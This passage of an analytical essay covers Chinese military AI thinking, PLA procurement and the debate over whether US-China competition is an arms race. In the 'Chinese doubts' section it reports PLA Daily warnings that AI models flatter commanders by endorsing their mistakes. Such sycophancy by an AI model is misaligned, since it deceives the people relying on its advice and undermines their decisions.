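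Sheng and colleagues divide this change into three phases. In the first, the PLA adds AI to its existing structure to improve particular tasks. In the second, once AI is used widely enough, the structure itself has to change, with fewer layers of command and some autonomous decisions. In the third, the system learns and adapts by itself, though Sheng and colleagues insist that this does not mean removing people.

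They also explain how one commander could direct so many machines. A hierarchy that passes reports up and orders down is too slow, so commanders would write rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and large numbers of "micro decision centres" would act within them. This develops the built-in command that Dahm described in 2020. It also relies on a very broad idea of human control, since the person with final authority over a strike may have exercised it only by writing a rule weeks earlier.

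### A commander who thinks with machines

Chinese theorists have also become more specific about how machines would help commanders think. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a *PLA Daily* article on cognition in intelligentized war, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) expect understanding of the battle to shift from one person's brain to people and machines working together. People would make the qualitative judgements and machines the quantitative ones. Commanders used to have too little information to work from, but would now need software to discard most of what they receive.

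The commander would also choose plans differently. Because the best plan keeps changing in a fast battle, the two authors would have software list the options with their probable costs and chances of success. The commander would then pick one that is good enough, rather than look for the best one as there may be time to do in a slow battle. The authors also hope that the software's output will sometimes contradict the commander's intuition or include an option nobody had considered.

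Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, has more confidence in optimization. Writing in *China Military Science* in 2026, Zhu wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's reporting (2026). Zhu also put cognitive warfare at the core of advanced combat power. This means influencing what an enemy perceives and decides, for instance through propaganda or by corrupting the data its systems rely on. In another article in the journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended that people and machines make decisions together.

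In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens describes a broader shift of interest from AI weapons towards an AI "battle brain" for command. PLA writers can also now study the use of AI in real wars, whereas in 2016 they were studying its use in a board game. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI had increased. The United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran in 2026.

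### Chinese doubts

Chinese specialists worry about whether this will work. Bresnick, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. They saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States, but many thought the PLA was still behind.

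Their concerns began with data, which the PLA struggled to collect, manage and analyse. They also wanted better sensors, stronger standards and more thorough testing, and doubted that communications would survive an intense war. A plan to paralyse the enemy's network is less attractive to a military that expects to lose its own. Many also distrusted the AI itself, fearing that it might hit friendly forces or civilians, or start or escalate a war. Bresnick reports in a related article, summarized by CSET, that some even feared nuclear escalation.

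Bresnick counted recommendations in the articles as evidence of shortcomings, because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA directly. The method is reasonable but may exaggerate some problems, since an engineer who calls for better sensors may only want funding. Still, the articles weaken Kania's early suggestion that the PLA might have fewer reservations about autonomy than the Americans.

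In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the *PLA Daily* had warned about sycophancy in newer AI models, meaning their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that endorses a commander's mistake cannot provide the independent second opinion that Zhang and Meng have in mind. Kong and colleagues feared that officers would lose their own skills, so the PLA's fighting ability would collapse if the software failed. Sheng and colleagues, worried that nobody could fully explain a model's decisions, proposed handing a decision back to people whenever the system's confidence was low. That safeguard would miss errors the system made with high confidence, and in the airfield example there would be little time to use it.

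Lim warns that the PLA's purges could corrupt the data its AI relies on, a problem that PLA writers have not discussed in print. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the PLA's most experienced commanders. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI that advises commanders would take in those reports. Targeting systems that work mainly from sensor data are much less exposed to this problem. Lim found some 340 *PLA Daily* articles about AI and data quality, and a growing number about fabricated data, but none that connected the purges with the data behind military AI. The absence of such articles does not prove that the data are bad, or that officers have missed the danger, since no one could safely publish the argument. But the leadership knows that units misreport,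 and its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

Ordinary units also lag behind the theory. Zhang Xicheng complains in the November commentary that some have received new equipment but still plan by old habits, using intelligentized platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. Zhang calls for more realistic training and, above all, speed, comparing intelligentization to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first. Two weeks earlier, in the same newspaper, Sheng and colleagues had listed an arms race among the dangers of military AI and called for international rules.

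## How the offset became a two-sided competition, and whether it is an arms race

The claim that an American plan to secure a lead produced a competition with China has four steps:

1. An offset keeps its value only while the rival cannot match it.
2. China was in a position to match the United States in AI.
3. China put money and effort into doing so.
4. The United States then treated China's effort as a reason for more of its own.

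All four could be true without the result being an arms race in the strict sense.

One objection to the first step is that a rival may find an offset too expensive to match. Hasik thinks the expense can even persuade a rival not to become an enemy. But AI is a poor way to impose such costs because it also has civilian uses. Robert Work planned to keep renewing a short lead, but if the Pentagon has to do so because the rival keeps catching up, the two are already competing.

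### Could China match it?

Hasik doubted in 2018 that AI was a lasting American strength, particularly against China. Unlike firms in the closed Soviet Union, Chinese firms could get the same commercial technology as American ones. Hasik thought Alphabet, Uber or Ford might well build a reliable self-driving truck before any defence contractor, because they stood to earn far more from it. The Pentagon would then have trouble keeping a rival from getting the technology, because it would not own it.

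The plan might even help China more than the United States. If both countries had AI that made guided weapons much better at destroying concentrated forces, the United States would have more to lose, because it fights far from home and depends on supply depots, ports, aircraft carriers and large airbases.

Hasik compares this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave the German navy some hope of catching up. Germany never did, and Hasik thinks it should have spent the money on submarines instead of battleships. A leader that introduces a new kind of weapon can therefore lose part of its lead, and a follower that copies the weapon can also end up worse off.

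Later events support Hasik's view of how fast AI spreads. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Commercial models have also reached the Chinese military. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

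The main objection is that AI depends on hardware, which the United States can restrict much more easily than ideas. Kania told Franz-Stefan Gady, in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), that AI would probably spread fast, but that its need for computing power made advanced chips strategically important. A small gap between two countries' models is also weak evidence of a small gap between their armed forces, which still need good data and trained officers. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied worried about both. China could match American AI models fairly quickly, but the PLA might not use them as well as the US military does.

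### What the PLA bought and tested

The best public evidence of China's effort comes from procurement records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state defence companies published in 2020. About 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts from April to November that year involved AI or autonomy. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021) put the share higher, at more than one in 20, for the main service branches alone. The PLA was buying AI mostly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles.

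McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties made up eleven of the top fifteen. But companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies had started after 2010. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the military-civil fusion policy had brought them in, but their presence fits Hasik's point that military AI now draws on a commercial industry.

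The PLA's requests for proposals give more detail about what it wants. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), the PLA has requested systems that recognize people by their face or walk, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Both kinds of document leave out classified purchases, and neither proves that the equipment works.

Drone swarm tests are easier to observe, but hardly easier to assess. CETC, a state-owned electronics company, flew swarms of 67, 119 and then, in May 2018, 200 fixed-wing drones. The Pentagon's Perdix demonstration had used about a hundred very small aircraft. In the essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania warns that a swarm's size is a poor guide to its ability, and that observers cannot easily tell how autonomous the drones are. The Chinese company Ehang set a Guinness record by flying 1,374 drones at once, but that does not show that it is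 ahead of either military.

By September 2025 the PLA was displaying a wider range of machines. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes a parade in Beijing with unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. Pairing these aircraft with piloted jets closely resembles the human-machine combat teaming on Work's 2015 list.

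None of this shows that China was responding to the Third Offset in particular, and much of what the PLA buys is meant to counter American forces rather than copy them. CSET found the PLA investing in systems to jam American sensors and networks, and in unmanned vehicles for undersea warfare, where the United States has traditionally been stronger. This is roughly the asymmetric response that Fan had forecast. Some Chinese work does respond to particular American projects. Breaking Defense reports that research papers and textbooks from Chinese defence universities name the American drone swarm projects Locust and Gremlins and discuss using machine learning against them. Whether China copies American weapons or counters them matters little to the wider argument, because either would end the American lead.

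### The American response

In June 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game*, by Work, who had left the Pentagon, and Greg Grant. They argued that China had been running its own offset strategy since the 1990s, aimed at American technology rather than numbers, and divided it into three phases. The PLA would first look for ways to fight a more advanced enemy. It would then reach rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, which might be enough to deter the United States from intervening near China. Finally, it would become technologically superior and push American forces back to or beyond the second island chain, which runs through Guam.

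The last of five "lines of effort" in this strategy was to lead the world in AI and use it for military superiority. The other four were acquiring technology through espionage and civilian industry, crippling American command networks, striking first with long-range missiles, and keeping secret weapons in reserve for a war.

Work and Grant admit that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, and that the phases are their own reconstruction in hindsight. A military that responded to American threats one at a time, without a long-term plan, might have bought many of the same things. Work and Grant's paper is therefore better evidence of American thinking than of Chinese intentions. Less than five years after Hagel's speech, Work, the chief advocate of the Third Offset, was describing China's pursuit of AI as part of an offset against the United States.

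Other American officials made similar arguments. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, quotes Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, who warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Kania writes in the Hoover Institution essay that worry about China's rise in AI influenced calls for a national strategy, and that the American AI Initiative of February 2019 was a step towards one. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

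But the United States also had reasons for military AI unrelated to China. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to sort through drone video with algorithms, and the military soon used it in the fight against ISIS. Kania told Gady that the American military's interest in data had arguably grown out of its recent low-intensity wars. Concern about China explains the urgency of later American policy better than it explains Project Maven.

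Each side can trace the competition to a move by the other. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two scholars in Shanghai, start with American military AI and present China's build-up as a forced response. Work and Grant start with China's decision to offset American technology, but they trace that decision to a series of events that began with the American victory over Iraq in 1991. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups to the Taiwan area in response to Chinese missile tests, and the PLA could not track them. Three years later, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing did not believe it. The missiles and networks that China built after these events were the Pentagon's reason for the Third Offset.

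### Does it meet the definition?

Scharre takes a strict definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under this definition, two or more countries must increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of military pressure from each other rather than domestic politics. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth is above 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

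Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the arms race conditions of rivalry and comparable strength, but that the spending was far too low to qualify. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

This figure is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth. It still supports Scharre's conclusion, because an item this small can hardly change the total. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in a year, AI spending would have to grow by $70 billion, fourteen times the whole 2020 amount.

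The published estimates are difficult to compare:

| Source | Country and period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gady | US, fiscal 2020 | Research and development on AI and machine learning | Almost $1 billion |
| Scharre, citing Bloomberg Government | US, fiscal 2020 | AI-related research and development | $5 billion |
| CSET | China, per year, based on 2020 contracts | AI-related systems and equipment, as a minimum | More than $1.6 billion |
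| McFaul and colleagues | China, 2023 and 2024 together | Public award notices that give a value | $535.5 million |

CSET judged in 2021 that the two militaries were spending roughly the same amount. China may have spent more than the lower American figure in the table, and its known minimum was about a third of the higher one. The Chinese sum for 2023 and 2024 is smaller, but that does not mean spending fell, because the sum includes only what the PLA published, and about a quarter of the notices gave no value.

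McFaul and colleagues' data allow a rough check on growth. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent. The contracts' stated value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. That is above Wallace's 10 percent threshold, but his threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, of which these contracts were a tiny part.

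China's whole military budget once grew that fast, averaging 11 percent a year in real terms between 1996 and 2015, according to Work and Grant. But the definition requires both rivals to speed up together, and the Pentagon was facing automatic cuts near the end of that period. China's economy was also growing quickly, so rivalry need not explain most of the increase.

On these numbers, military AI had not produced an arms race in the strict sense by 2020, and the Chinese contracts of 2023 and 2024 do not change that. This evidence is not enough to judge 2026, because Scharre's American figure is now six years old and he limited his conclusion to spending "at least at present". If both defence budgets jumped and much of the increase went to AI, that would be an arms race under the same definition. Scharre also notes that some scholars define arms races without a clear numerical threshold.

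Scharre did not think the competition was safe, because officials who believe they are in a race may put AI systems into service before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Schedule pressure from budget deadlines, without any foreign rival, led its developers to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

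Scharre also worries about speed. In 2016 Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines make decisions, and the machines were faster even when their decisions were bad. Each side might hand over more decisions just to keep up, and neither would gain an advantage. Automated trading can similarly cause sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading for everyone, and no authority can do the same for two militaries.

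### Harder to count than battleships

In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Kania rejects the phrase "arms race" for a different reason, pointing out that AI is not a weapon, or even a single technology, and that researchers and companies in the two countries also work together. Kania prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm further.

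In the Hoover Institution essay, Kania argues that AI makes this dilemma worse because its effects are hard to observe. A naval attaché in 1906 could count battleships under construction, but a destroyer looks the same after it gets new target-recognition software. Each military therefore has to guess how much the other has improved, and one that guesses too high will spend more. Its rival sees that spending and has a new reason to worry. Kania does not rule out a real arms race later if the competition intensifies.

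Ding and Jiang (2025) follow this reasoning from the Chinese side in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a paper on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the two countries. They warn that this technology may set off an "intelligentized arms race". They fear that it will help the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines, and so weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They add that states arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. An agreement to limit military AI would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile launchers but have no good way to check software, which can sit on ordinary computers and change within weeks. It would also involve many more parties, because commercial firms develop much of the technology.

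Ding and Jiang advise China to strengthen its own AI forces, with better chips, algorithms, early warning and command systems, so that it can overtake on the curve. They also recommend international rules and talks with Washington. An American official could reasonably see this build-up as a reason to spend more, just as Ding and Jiang see American programmes as a reason for China to strengthen its forces. By their own definition, arms-race stability is low when one side's build-up makes the other follow. Still, some of their proposals might calm a crisis. Better early warning would give leaders more time to decide, and Kania thinks it could also make China more confident that it could respond to an attack.

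Qi Haotian of Peking University disagrees that this is a security dilemma. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection on AI in the two countries, Qi argues that neither side is content with things as they are and both hope new technology will change the balance in their favour, so they may "win the race but lose security". Qi writes that neither government will accept weakness in military AI and that each treats the other's new systems as pressure to do more, although China says it does not engage in an AI arms race with other countries.

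Qi's objection is strong, because the Third Offset was a plan to restore a lead and many Chinese writers openly hope to overtake the United States. But a government may also seek a lead because it thinks only a lead will keep it safe, and its rival cannot easily tell which motive it has. The motive matters for policy because better information could slow a competition driven mostly by fear, whereas two sides that each want to be ahead for its own sake would have to bargain over limits that neither has much reason to accept.

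### Race language and government talks

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for opposite purposes. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned of one in an open letter against autonomous weapons. More recently, American politicians and companies have used the idea to argue against regulation. Abiri calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025, Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing the race to China. Abiri objects that a lead that lasts only months is not worth a permanent loss of oversight.

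In research on AI risk, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) also describes arms race dynamics as already observable, in a discussion of how smaller wars might speed up military AI. This description is defensible if "arms race" means that rivals are copying and countering each other, but it would need much more evidence under Wallace's definition.

Meanwhile, Chinese and US officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official dialogue on AI. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump met in Beijing and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Scholars and former officials have kept up unofficial contacts throughout, including fourteen rounds of dialogue that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has run with the Brookings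 Institution since 2019.

In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 agreement. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and expects secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification to limit what the governments can agree on soon.

Qi proposes a narrow emergency channel for incidents in which an AI system behaves dangerously. The two sides would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the incident happened, which part of the government or military it affected, whether someone might have faked it, and what they had done to contain it. They would leave the question of blame for later. Such a channel might stop a malfunction from turning into a fight, but it would not reveal how good either military's software was.
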